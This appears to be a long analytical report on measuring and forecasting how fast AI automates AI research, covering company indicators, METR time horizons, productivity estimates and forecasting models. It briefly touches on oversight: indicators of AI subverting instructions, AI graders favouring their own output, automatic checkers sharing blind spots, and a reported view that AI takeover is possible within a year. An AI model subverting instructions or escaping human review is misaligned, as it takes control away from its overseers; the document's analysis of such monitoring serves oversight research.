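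Reliability could be a threshold of this kind. AI that does a research task almost well enough still needs a person to check its work until errors are rare enough. Suppose a task takes a researcher eight hours, checking the AI's version takes one hour, and an uncaught error wastes 108 hours of later work. If the AI's error rate is *e*, checking every task and redoing the failures takes an average of 1 + 8*e* hours per task, while skipping the checks wastes an average of 108*e* hours. Checking therefore saves time only when the error rate is above 1%.

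| Error rate | Hours per task with checking | Hours lost per task without checking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 1.80 | 10.8 |
| 5% | 1.40 | 5.4 |
| 1% | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| 0.1% | 1.01 | 0.11 |

Even as the AI's error rate falls from 10% to 1%, the researcher still spends more than an hour on each task. Below 1%, checking takes more time than it saves, and the researcher no longer does routine work on the task.

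The longer a project is, the more steeply its success rate rises as AI makes fewer errors per step. If a project has 100 steps and any error ruins it, AI that gets each step right 98% of the time finishes 13% of projects correctly. At 99% it finishes 37%, and at 99.9% it finishes 90%.

This explains why human involvement in one task might end quickly. The automated share would jump only if many tasks crossed their thresholds at about the same time, which is the weakest premise because tasks tolerate different error rates. A mistake in a draft chart takes minutes to fix, while a mistake in a company's main training run could waste months. Suppose the tolerable error rate ranges from 10% for some tasks to 0.01% for others, and AI's error rate halves every six months. People would then stop checking AI's work task by task over five years. If the tolerable rates all lay between 1% and 0.25%,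 it would take one year.

A good automatic checker could let AI cross the thresholds for different tasks at about the same time. If a second AI caught nine errors in ten, the effective error rate would fall tenfold on every task at once, equivalent to about 20 months of progress at that rate. Companies have a strong reason to build such a checker because human review is a bottleneck. However, the checker would have to make different mistakes from the AI it checked, because two similar models may overlook the same errors.

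The automated share of AI research can give a late signal if it counts only work that AI does with little supervision. Anthropic's estimate of this share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. The error rate on supervised work would give an earlier signal, but it becomes harder to measure as it falls. To be 95% confident that errors occur less than 0.1% of the time, a company needs about 3,000 checked tasks without an error. At an hour per check, that is well over a year's work for one person, and a company in a hurry may stop checking before it has that evidence.

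The reliability argument would be wrong about AI research if the hours people spend on each task fell roughly in line with the error rate, or if different tasks stopped needing supervision years apart. Companies could check this in their own time records.

### One release, many tasks

Companies release new models at intervals, which can make smooth progress look like a jump. If the share of research tasks AI could do rose by three percentage points a month, and a company released a model every six months, outsiders would see the share rise by 18 points with each release. The company would see a steady rise because it tests unfinished models.

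In his 2021 debate with Christiano, Yudkowsky pointed to the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3, when many abilities seemed to appear together. GPT-3 used 300 times as much training compute as GPT-2, which is about two years of progress at Davidson's rate, so a gradual model would also predict a large change across many tasks.

Testing versions of intermediate size would distinguish between the two explanations. If a model trained with 20 times GPT-2's compute had about half of the new abilities, the jump would come from the spacing of the releases. This result would fit Christiano's view, and a company could use the smaller versions to predict what the full one would do. If the abilities appeared together only near full size, the method would have a threshold. Many research tasks may depend on one missing skill, such as keeping track of a project for weeks, and a model that acquired it could do all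 of them. A regulator who saw only the released model could not tell which explanation was right, and either way would have less time to prepare than the company.

### No agreed alarm

Yudkowsky argues in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that even a steadily rising signal may not lead anyone to act. The essay, which is about AI with human-like general abilities, starts with how people behave in a room that fills with smoke. A student who is alone responds 75% of the time. People who see others sitting calmly often stay put because they are afraid of looking foolish. A fire alarm makes it socially acceptable to leave, even when it is weaker evidence of fire than the smoke.

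Yudkowsky's next premise is that no event in AI plays this role. According to the explainer *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?*, many people once proposed chess, Go, conversation that passes for human, art or driving as signs that AGI was imminent. AI achieved these, but few people took them as the signal. The explainer's example of a possible alarm is a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, if people agreed beforehand on what it would mean. AFP reported in July 2026 that systems from two Chinese companies had scored 100% on that year's Olympiad.

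He adds that key technologies often still seem decades away five years before they arrive, even to scientists working on them. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) quoted his conclusion that people can either act without an alarm or wait until it is, at best, too late to help much.

The claim about experts is weaker than it sounds because it covers only technologies that did arrive, and a technology that really is decades away also seems decades away. Experts' sense that a technology is far off is therefore poor evidence either way. In a MetaFilter discussion of the essay, one reader objected that AI had the opposite history, because people had been calling it ten years away since long before the reader was born. Repeated false alarms could also lead people to ignore a true one, which would support Yudkowsky's conclusion for a different reason.

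His argument doesn't need the automated share to jump. It also applies to a share that rises by a few points every quarter, if each rise has a ready explanation: the new tasks were easy, the company counted them generously, or the hard part remains. The argument doesn't show that the evidence is missing, and a company or government that decides alone can act on ambiguous evidence.

An agreement made in advance could replace an alarm, and AI companies' written capability thresholds are an attempt at such an agreement. But METR's uncertainty about Anthropic's threshold shows that they can be hard to apply. Yudkowsky's argument would be much weaker if people who had disagreed about AI changed their plans because a model reached a milestone chosen beforehand.

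## What the indicators inside AI companies show

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began publishing figures on how much of their own research AI does, and outside groups tested the companies' models on research work. These measurements bear on two premises of the argument for advance warning: that people can measure the rise in the automated share, and that the measurements show how near full automation is. The evidence for the first is fairly good. The evidence for the second is weaker, because some indicators stop registering progress long before full automation and others can rise when it is no closer.

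### The share of work that AI leads

Anthropic's index is the nearest thing to a direct measurement of the automated share. It appears in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026), which also covers how well people oversee the company's AI agents and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic samples its staff's work and grades each piece from 0 to 5 by how much of it AI does. Claude gives most of the grades, and Anthropic compares them with grades from staff. Claude's share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August on this scale, but none of the work was fully autonomous. Anthropic will publish the measures regularly, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026).

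The 26% figure is the share of work above a cut-off, and that share can rise sharply while AI improves steadily. For example, a company's task grades might form a bell curve, with about two thirds of them within half a grade of the average, and the average might rise in steps of half a grade.

| Average grade | Share at grade 4 or above | Share at grade 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.7 | 0.5% | 0% |
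| 3.2 | 5% | 0% |
| 3.7 | 27% | 0.5% |
| 4.2 | 66% | 5% |
| 4.7 | 92% | 27% |

Over the first three rows, the share at grade 4 or above rises from almost nothing to 27%, much as Anthropic's did between February and August. Anthropic's figures therefore don't show that AI's abilities improved faster over those months. In this example, the share at grade 4 or above is also a leading indicator of the share at grade 5, which follows the same path two steps later. The delay would be longer if the last grade, at which people stop supervising, were harder to reach than the one before.

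The index can also rise because AI adds work that nobody would otherwise have done. Anthropic reports that in April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes for a class of software errors, which the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years. Suppose staff do 100 units of work, and AI then adds and leads 35 more units of this kind. AI now leads 35 of 135 units, or 26%, although people still lead everything they led before. The true effect at Anthropic is surely less extreme. A sample of current work can also understate automation, because staff may put the time they save into the hardest remaining tasks, which then make up more of the sample.

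Claude is also grading its own contribution, which may bias the grades. In November 2026, Epoch AI gave six leading models tasks from Epoch's own work, and the models preferred their own output to better work by people (*Our latest work*). Comparing Claude's grades with those from staff is only a partial check, because staff tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. A constant bias would have little effect on the trend, but the bias may change whenever a new Claude model takes over the grading. Anthropic could check for this by having the newest model regrade the February sample.

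Epoch AI estimates the automated share from outside the companies, using a list of research tasks. Its researchers graded the tasks by their own judgement, and Epoch AI calls the grades quite subjective. The list has the advantage of being more detailed than O\*NET, the standard database of American jobs, which has entries too broad to grade usefully, such as analysing problems to develop solutions that involve hardware and software. Epoch AI split a task whenever AI might take over its parts at very different times, because a single grade would hide the part that needs people longest.

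Epoch AI says it would need to know which tasks AI must master before an intelligence explosion can start to turn the grades into a forecast, and the list doesn't identify those tasks. AI might also improve itself by a route that doesn't resemble human research, which a list of people's tasks wouldn't cover. Epoch AI has graded the tasks only once, in June, so the grades won't show how fast automation is advancing until it grades them again.

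### Agent hours and human interventions

AI usage is easier to measure than the share of research work that has been automated. OpenAI added up how long its research organisation's coding agents ran and converted the total into eight-hour workdays. In mid-August 2026, the agents ran for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, their total was below the human total. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that the count includes agents that work in parallel and subagents that other agents start. One agent per researcher, running around the clock, would almost account for the figure, since 3.1 workdays is 24.8 hours.

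Running time is a poor measure of output, because it would halve if a new model did the same work in half the time. It also can't be used to rank companies, because their figures cover different groups. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that interactive agents ran for six hours for every hour the company's employees worked in August, while OpenAI looked only at its research organisation.

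Agent hours show how far a company has adopted AI, which lags behind what AI can do. They also show where people are becoming the constraint. Wilmers and colleagues find that human attention now limits what agents achieve. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce, so if that output doubled, reading it would fill the week. If staff then left more of it unread, agent hours would keep rising while people understood less of the work. If they gave the agents less to do instead, the hours would level off even though AI was no less capable. Either way, agent hours would not show how close AI was to working without people.

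The rate at which people step in is a more useful indicator. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at tasks that researchers gave them, and to estimate how long each task would have taken a person. Success rates generally rose from January to July, but people still stepped in on more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. If a project consists of five such tasks in a row, at most half of such tasks need no help, and interventions are independent, then at most about 3% of projects would need no help. Full automation requires the intervention rate to fall almost to zero on both short and long tasks, and each drop along the way is informative.

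OpenAI's figures leave out sessions whose outcome was uncertain. These may include much of the work that is hardest to hand over to AI, since research often has no clear measure of success. Anthropic has a similar indicator, in which Claude judges whether Claude clearly succeeded without needing corrections. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended tasks was 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Both companies' trends also depend on which tasks staff choose to hand over. The success rate understates a model's improvement if staff give better models harder tasks, and overstates it if they learn which requests tend to work.

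OpenAI has also noticed that its researchers ask one another for less help. Attendance fell in 2026 at several teams' regular sessions for troubleshooting colleagues' experiments, and one team stopped holding them. Traffic in one of the main internal support channels fell too. This evidence is informal, but researchers had no reason to inflate it. It indicates that AI has taken over a task that used to slow research down.

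### Ability tests and their ceilings

A model may be able to do a task before anyone trusts it with the job, so tests can reveal abilities that are not yet used in practice. Chan, Padarath and colleagues class these tests as leading indicators of whether AI research could be automated. The best known measure is METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes with 50% probability, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans. To estimate it, METR times skilled programmers on a set of software tasks, gives the same tasks to a model, and fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the human time.

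According to Understanding AI, the horizon was about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. It doubled about every six months from GPT-4 to o1, and about every three and a half months from o1 to Opus 4.6.

A model that fails half the time still needs a person to check its work, so METR also publishes the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, called its 80% horizon. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* recommends using this figure to decide how much work to hand over without review. In early 2026, Chan, Padarath and colleagues gave the best model's 80% horizon as 1 hour 10 minutes, when the best 50% horizons were between about six and twelve hours.

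METR can measure time horizons only up to a limit because it needs tasks that models fail. Even after METR expanded its test in January 2026, only 31 of the tasks took people eight hours or more. METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more and said this was near the upper end of what it could measure without new tasks.

A calculation shows why the estimate becomes unreliable there. Suppose a model passes 28 of the 31 long tasks, each of which takes a person 12 hours, and its success rate falls from 80% to 50% when tasks get five times longer. The fitted horizon is about 160 hours, or four working weeks. But the model's true success rate could be anywhere from 75% to 97%, which would put the horizon anywhere from 43 to 600 hours. Longer tasks would fix this, but having one person do each of 31 month-long tasks once would take about two and a half person-years, while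 models whose horizon doubles every four months would go from a 16-hour horizon to a month-long one in just over a year.

Models have also reached the top of other tests. In fifteen months, they went from reproducing the results of about 20% of the published papers in CORE-Bench, a test of computational research, to almost all of them. Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy had also saturated by the time of its February 2026 risk report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that the company's judgement about automated research therefore rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff about whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher. METR considered the survey weak evidence because of its small size, its wording and because people find it hard to answer such questions accurately. Even if 16 randomly chosen staff all gave the same answer, a sixth of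 all staff could plausibly disagree.

AI can saturate a test and still be unable to do the job. In November, Epoch AI tested six models on its own work, and none met the standard it expects of its employees. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are roughly level on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks, but in this test Fable scored 82% and Astra 65%. The models reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and struggled to pick out the main findings. The tasks come from a small research group and may not be typical of a large AI company, but the weaknesses are in the part of research where people still do most of the work.

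METR (2026), in a July note, calls acceleration in AI's abilities a lagging measure. If AI speeds up research this month, the gain appears in test scores only after the company has finished a model that uses the new methods. Acceleration may also have a cause other than AI's help with research. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three of its four measures of ability, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. These models' scores rise two to three times as fast as those of other models, and that could have happened even if people had done all the research behind them.

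### Why counting code overstates the gain

Claude's share of Anthropic's new code rose from a few percent before February 2025 to above 80% in May 2026. The typical engineer there added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality.

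Suppose a researcher spends half their time coding and half on other work, such as choosing what to try and interpreting results, and AI makes the coding five times faster. If the code that used to take an hour to write is only useful with an hour of the other work, the two together now take 1.2 hours instead of 2, and the researcher gets 1.67 times as much done.

The same researcher might still spend 20 hours a week on code but produce five times as much, with AI writing all of it. Without AI, that week's work would take 120 hours instead of 40, so the researcher could truthfully report a threefold gain. But the other work still gets only 20 hours. If that work limits the results, the extra code does not speed up research.

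Real researchers are somewhere between these cases. In 2025, Redwood Research guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of the code, because AI lets people generate a lot of low-value code with little effort.

Thomas Kwa of METR thinks the eightfold figure is still evidence of a sizeable gain in research output. If research needed code and other work in fixed proportions, with half the time going to each, and nobody wrote more code than they needed, code output could never more than double. Since it rose eightfold, either much of the extra code has little value, or people can use it in place of other work, for example by testing four versions of an idea instead of thinking hard about which is best. If research output depends equally on code and other work, in proportion to the square root of each, then eight times the code with the same amount of other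 work would multiply output by 2.8. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his conclusion. One reader, responding to his argument, describes testing more product ideas than before but finding good ones about as often.

Staff surveys are also an imperfect measure. The fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported was the median answer in a March 2026 poll of 130 people from its research teams. The poll compared their output with Mythos Preview to their output without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. That wording should exclude the low-value extras, but respondents had to imagine how long work would take without tools they use every day. Anthropic expected the true gain to be somewhat lower.

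Controlled trials, in which developers do some tasks with AI and others without, now err in the opposite direction, understating how much AI helps. METR (2026) reported in February that its trials were missing the tasks on which developers expected AI to help most, and probably also the most active users of AI. It therefore thinks its estimate is likely a lower bound. METR had also cut developers' pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have made them less willing to work without AI. As AI improves, fewer developers will accept tasks without it, so the trials will become less informative.

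### From faster staff to faster progress

In April 2026, Redwood Research responded to the fourfold figure by distinguishing three possible meanings. The first is that Anthropic does as well with AI as it would without AI if its staff did everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. Redwood Research estimated, with low confidence, that the gain by that measure was about 1.55 times. The second is that AI is as useful as having four times as many staff, which differs from a fourfold speedup because new people duplicate one another's work. The third is that this week's work would have taken four times as long without AI, which also differs because some of that work is not worth much.

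Redwood Research then converted staff speed into the pace of AI progress. If staff become *s* times faster and computing power stays the same, it estimates that research on algorithms goes *s*^0.55 times faster. About two thirds of AI progress comes from this research and one third from larger training runs, which staff speed doesn't affect, so:

pace of AI progress = 2/3 × *s*^0.55 + 1/3

The exponent reflects how much research depends on labour rather than computing power, and Redwood Research considers 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible too.

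| Staff speed | Pace with exponent 0.3 | Pace with exponent 0.55 | Pace with exponent 0.7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.55 times | 1.1 times | 1.2 times | 1.2 times |
| 4 times | 1.3 times | 1.8 times | 2.1 times |
| 5.3 times | 1.4 times | 2.0 times | 2.5 times |
| 40 times | 2.3 times | 5.4 times | 9.2 times |

Anthropic estimates that doubling its pace would take ten times the observed gain, which would be a fortyfold gain if the poll was right. In this formula, a fortyfold gain doubles the pace only if the exponent is about 0.25, which is below the lowest value Redwood Research considers. The formula is also less reliable for gains above thirtyfold. Either Anthropic thinks computing power limits research more than Redwood Research thinks it does, or the poll's fourfold figure doesn't mean that staff work four times as fast.

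Anthropic treats a doubling of its research pace as a threshold when it assesses the risks of automated research. In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, the company said that AI made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version, which METR read. There, the central estimate of the speedup was just below a factor of two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

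None of these estimates is precise enough to show whether the company is above or below a threshold of two. The same is true of METR's November estimate, which is based on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index and covers models since October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the central figure as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The central figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

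METR's estimate can also serve as a rough check on the productivity dispute. If AI caused 80% of a 1.9-fold acceleration, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Under Redwood Research's formula, staff would have to work nearly four times as fast to produce that speedup, or about twice as fast with the lower figure of 1.4. Both results are above the 1.55 that Redwood Research guessed in April, and the higher one is close to what Anthropic's staff reported.

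The comparison has several weak points. Better models came out between April and the autumn, so the gain may have grown. METR compared Anthropic with its own past, when AI already helped a little. As Lorica notes, much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, on which AI may have improved faster than on the rest of research.

Even so, the range has narrowed since spring, when the two competing estimates were gains of about 1.5 times and four times. The amount by which better models raise research productivity also determines whether acceleration can sustain itself, so narrowing the range further would be very useful. Redwood Research suggests surveying staff who understand the different definitions and have thought about AI forecasting, and having an outside group run the survey the same way at every company.

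### Evidence that fits rival forecasts

No single indicator tracks both how much AI does and how much remains, so Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose that companies collect several. Some measure how far AI has replaced people:

- Time allocation is how researchers divide their hours among tasks.
- Capital share is the part of research spending that goes on computing power and other capital rather than on people.
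- Headcount is the number of researchers, and compute distribution is how a company divides its chips among uses.

Other indicators cover people's control over the work, including how often companies use AI in high-stakes decisions, what AI systems have permission to do, how often AI subverts its instructions, and how many of its errors reviewers initially missed. Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose that governments receive some of these figures in confidence.

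Indicators are more informative together than separately. If a company uses AI for more high-stakes decisions while reviewers find more defects in AI's work, people are losing control of the process faster than either indicator alone would show.

Time allocation comes closest to measuring how much research work is left to automate. If researchers spend 80% of their hours on tasks that AI can't yet help with, then by Amdahl's law, making all their other work instant would speed them up at most 1.25 times. Any larger gain would require AI to learn some of the remaining tasks. Collecting time data takes more effort than counting staff or chips, because researchers must record their hours or use software that does it for them. The task categories also need updating as new kinds of work appear. Anthropic staff, for example, now spend time on what Wilmers and colleagues call meta-work, such as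 building tools to keep track of their agents, which a task list from a few years ago would not have included.

Capital share is easier to collect but harder to interpret. In August 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices customers pay, or about $150,000 over a working year. The heaviest tenth of users each used more than $7,000 a day. This spending would raise the capital share, but so would buying chips for a larger training run, which doesn't replace researchers.

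More data will not necessarily bring forecasters closer together, because rival views of automated research can fit the same evidence, as CSET found in its January 2026 report on its workshop. For example, forecasters who expect an intelligence explosion and those who expect a plateau would both have predicted the rising AI-led share, additional code, longer time horizons and frequent human interventions in the 2026 figures. Those who expect an explosion can read the figures as the first part of a steep curve, while those who expect a plateau can say that AI has taken over the work with clear goals and checkable answers but lacks the separate ability to choose good problems.

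Anthropic thinks AI's judgement might not improve with more computing power and data, in which case progress would need a new idea. It also thinks judgement might be one more skill that AI lacks for a while and then acquires, as happened with explaining jokes.

The evidence on judgement so far is thin. In Anthropic's test on researchers' detours, its best model scored 64% in April 2026, up from 51% in November 2025. The test covered only 129 moments, so the rise is about twice the size of a typical chance difference, and another Claude model did the judging.

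Experiments can provide a better test of research judgement. Chan, Padarath and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would score higher on benchmarks, in some cases better than human experts did. An AI company could run this test continuously by having its researchers and newest model rank the ideas before each batch of experiments, then comparing both rankings with the results. If the model overtook the researchers on every kind of idea, it would be hard to maintain that AI lacks research judgement. If models stayed behind for several generations while their other scores kept rising, people who expect a plateau would have evidence that the present indicators can't provide.

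## How much time separates today's share from full automation

A regulator who learns that AI leads 26% of the research and development at a leading company can't tell from that figure alone how long full automation will take. That depends on how fast AI takes over the other 74%, and forecasts published in 2026 range from two months to about six years.

### From the length of a task to a share of the work

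Tadepalli offers a way to turn one indicator into time. The method starts from METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes half the time. It then assumes that an AI can do every research task up to its horizon and none beyond it, and that the lengths of long tasks follow a Pareto distribution. In such a distribution, each doubling of length cuts the amount of work in longer tasks by the same fraction:

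share of working hours in tasks longer than *T* = constant × *T*^(−*k*)

The tail index *k* determines how quickly the share of research hours spent on tasks above a given length falls as that length increases. Tadepalli's central estimate is 1.31, so each doubling of the length reduces the share to 2^(−1.31), or about 40%, of its previous value. If half of all research hours went into tasks longer than eight hours, a fifth would go into tasks longer than sixteen, and 8% into tasks longer than 32. An AI whose horizon doubles therefore takes over about 60% of the work that people still had to do, whatever its starting horizon.

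Since 2023 the horizon has doubled about every 131 days. If the automated share was 26% in mid-August 2026 and the horizon keeps doubling at that rate, people would still do 30% of the work in late December, one doubling later, and 12% by early May 2027. The automated share would pass 90% after 2.2 doublings, or nine to ten months, and 99% after 4.7 doublings, or about 20 months, in spring 2028. Going from 99% to 99.9% would take another 11 months.

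The table changes one input at a time.

| Assumption | Remaining work automated per doubling | Months from 26% to 90% | Months from 26% to 99% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Central case: index 1.31, doubling every 131 days | 60% | 9.5 | 20 |
| Index 1.87 | 73% | 6.6 | 14 |
| Index 0.52 | 30% | 24 | 51 |
| Doubling every 196 days, the average for 2019–2025 | 60% | 14 | 31 |
| No further growth in training compute | 60% | 21 | 44 |

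At the low end of the tail estimate, AI needs two years to reach 90% and 4.3 years to reach 99%. The data can't rule this out. Tadepalli fitted the central value to 15 tasks, the ones in METR's collection that took skilled people more than four hours, and the longest of these took 18.5 hours. Including every task above one hour gives the estimate of 0.52. Issues that open-source developers worked on in their own projects give the estimate of 1.87, but METR had asked those developers for short issues. To reach 99%, the horizon would have to grow about 27-fold, so most of the calculation concerns tasks far longer than any in the fit.

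The last row matters for anyone considering a cap on computing power. Part of the horizon's growth comes from larger training runs, and Tadepalli attributes only 46% of the growth to better software. If companies stopped adding computing power and software kept improving at the same rate, the horizon would take 285 days to double. None of the rows accounts for AI speeding up the software work, which would shorten the doubling time.

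### Why the 26% doesn't fit the formula

The worked example puts Anthropic's figure into Tadepalli's formula, which describes a different share. In METR's collection, tasks longer than four hours account for 74% of the working time, so the formula would give an AI with a four-hour horizon a share of 26%. Claude Mythos Preview already had a horizon of at least 16 hours in April 2026, which would put the share at about 88%, but four months later AI led 26% of the work by Anthropic's count.

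Much of the gap probably comes from what each number measures. METR's tasks have a clear scope and automatic scoring, and an AI may fail half of them, whereas Anthropic counts real work that AI led. Tadepalli avoids the problem by using the formula only to estimate how fast the remaining work shrinks, not how much remains.

Automation was also slower than the central estimate predicted. Under that estimate, the share of work left to people would have fallen from 99% to 28% between February and August 2026. By Anthropic's count, it fell to 74%.

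Task length may also be the wrong way to rank the last tasks to be automated. Deciding which of two research directions to fund might take an experienced person an afternoon, while a month of routine software fixes might be easy for AI. If the final few percent consists of judgements like the funding decision, a longer time horizon won't necessarily enable AI to make them. The Pareto formula also approaches 100% without ever reaching it, so anyone who uses it for warning has to decide whether 99% is close enough. Tadepalli says the model is unsuited to analysing full automation.

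### An S-shaped alternative

Thomas Kwa built a model with a different curve in February 2026, in about 15 hours of work. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) has eight parameters, and the share in it depends on effective compute, *E*:

automated work ÷ remaining work = (*E* ÷ *E*₅₀)^*v*

*E*₅₀ is the effective compute at which AI can do half of AI research, and *v* measures how readily more effective compute increases automation. The left-hand side is the odds of automation, which are 1 at a share of 50% and 99 at a share of 99%. On this curve, the share rises slowly at first, fastest around the middle, and slowly again as it nears 100%.

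Raising the automated share of AI research from 26% to 99% multiplies the odds by about 280. Kwa's range for *v* is wide enough that this could take between 5,000 and 20 billion times as much effective compute. Effective compute grows about 13-fold a year at the model's starting rates, and if that rate held, the increase would take 3.3 to 9.2 years. The full model also includes AI's help with research, which shortens this time, and the growing difficulty of software improvements and slower growth in chips after 2029, which lengthen it. In the median result, AI does more than 99% of AI research in 2032.

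Kwa made several deliberately cautious assumptions, such as that every task is indispensable and that AI never reaches 100% automation. The forecast is most sensitive to *v* and to how fast software improvements get harder to find. An unfavourable value for either one delays 99% automation by a year or more, but the date moves past 2036 only if both are unfavourable.

Kwa's starting share was between 25% and 50% in January 2026, when Anthropic's figure for AI-led work was under 1%. The figures are compatible because Kwa derives the share from how much AI speeds up researchers. By Amdahl's law, a share of 50% corresponds to researchers working twice as fast, even if people supervise every piece of work. Putting Anthropic's February figure into METR's model would delay the forecast date of full automation by many years without justification.

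With few measurements, the estimated time to full automation depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. Two curves can fit Anthropic's figures for February and August exactly, with the first rounded up to 1%, and reach 99% years apart. If AI takes over a fixed fraction of the remaining work every six months, as in the Pareto formula, that fraction is a quarter, and 99% is more than seven years away from August. If instead the odds (the automated share divided by the remaining share) multiply by a fixed factor every six months, that factor is 35, and 99% is less than ten months away.

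The estimated time to full automation also depends on where the curve is assumed to level off. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses an S-shaped curve for coding that levels off at 105% by default, so that AI can eventually do every coding task. This curve reaches 100% when an otherwise identical curve with a 100% ceiling has reached only 95%. Kwa calls the 105% somewhat arbitrary, and no data on partly automated coding could confirm it.

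### How one group's dates have moved

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. The group considered 2027 the most likely year, though its median dates were somewhat later. Its next model, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (December 2025), put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the previous model had, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before that point.

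Two months later, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace the scenario predicted. At that pace, the scenario's one-year takeoff would instead last from late 2027 to mid-2029. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median date for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An Automated Coder automates only the coding part of AI research, and is defined as an AI so good that the leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write code.

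By August the group had lost confidence in time horizons as its main guide, because nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) preferred a calculation based on how much AI speeds up coding. Kokotajlo's median estimates were that AI made coders twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to 20 times normal speed. On these estimates, the gain has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder in May 2028.

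Calculations from time horizons and from AI companies' revenue gave similar dates, and Kokotajlo took this as a reason for more confidence. But Kokotajlo had guessed the inputs to all three calculations, and the AI Futures Project acknowledges that its forecasters may have unconsciously favoured their existing views.

The forecast dates moved again in November, after METR estimated the pace of progress at Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated from that estimate that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. All six now think a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. At roughly that point, a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers without any AI. This is close to full automation, although AI could still be worse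 than people at some tasks and make up for it at others.

The group's methods give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. Extending the trend in Anthropic's automation grades gives late 2027, and extending the trend in staff's estimates of their own productivity gives mid-2028. The February date is the median of the simulated futures in which AI speeds up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026. In August, even the most aggressive version of the group's model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large, and the group hasn't worked out why the model's forecast was off.

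The date is later if we also require a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May. The starting estimate is uncertain too. If the pace is 1.4, METR's lower figure, AI's part would be only about 1.3.

In mid-August, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive before 2029, which was then more than 28 months away. On 10 November, the likely date was less than 14 months away. A government that had planned around the August forecast would have lost half its preparation time in three months, even though AI capabilities had not jumped.

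Others agree with the direction of the change but not its size. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of such a system in 2027 somewhat below 50% and says he would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. He also reports that Paul Christiano, who argued for a gradual takeoff in 2018, now thinks a takeover by AI is possible within six to twelve months, so expecting gradual progress doesn't rule out expecting very little time.

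### What the companies and other forecasters predict

OpenAI's goal is to build a "true automated researcher" by March 2028. Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, a policy think tank, trace that date to a 2025 statement by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. They also quote Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who said in January 2026 that AI might be only one to two years from autonomously building its next generation.

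It may be hard to tell whether OpenAI has met such a goal, as with its earlier target, the "research intern". In October the forecasting service FutureSearch (2026) gave only a 43% chance that OpenAI's September announcement satisfied that milestone, because the company had specified an autonomous system. FutureSearch also gave a 31% chance that Google DeepMind would report crossing one of its thresholds for automated machine-learning research by the end of 2027.

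Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, chose a more concrete end point, a leading model that autonomously trains its own successor. In *Automating AI Research*, written in May 2026 and based mostly on public benchmarks and papers, he put the chance of this at 30% by the end of 2027 and 60% by the end of 2028. He argues that AI research consists largely of engineering, such as enlarging a system, finding what breaks and fixing it, and that AI can already do most of this engineering.

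Clark did not expect full automation in 2027 because AI research also needs some creative insight, which AI had not yet shown in a major way. The AI-aided proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November weakens that argument, though Clark had warned that mathematics might be unusually suited to AI. If no model has trained its successor by the end of 2028, he thinks this will reveal a fundamental deficiency in the current approach.

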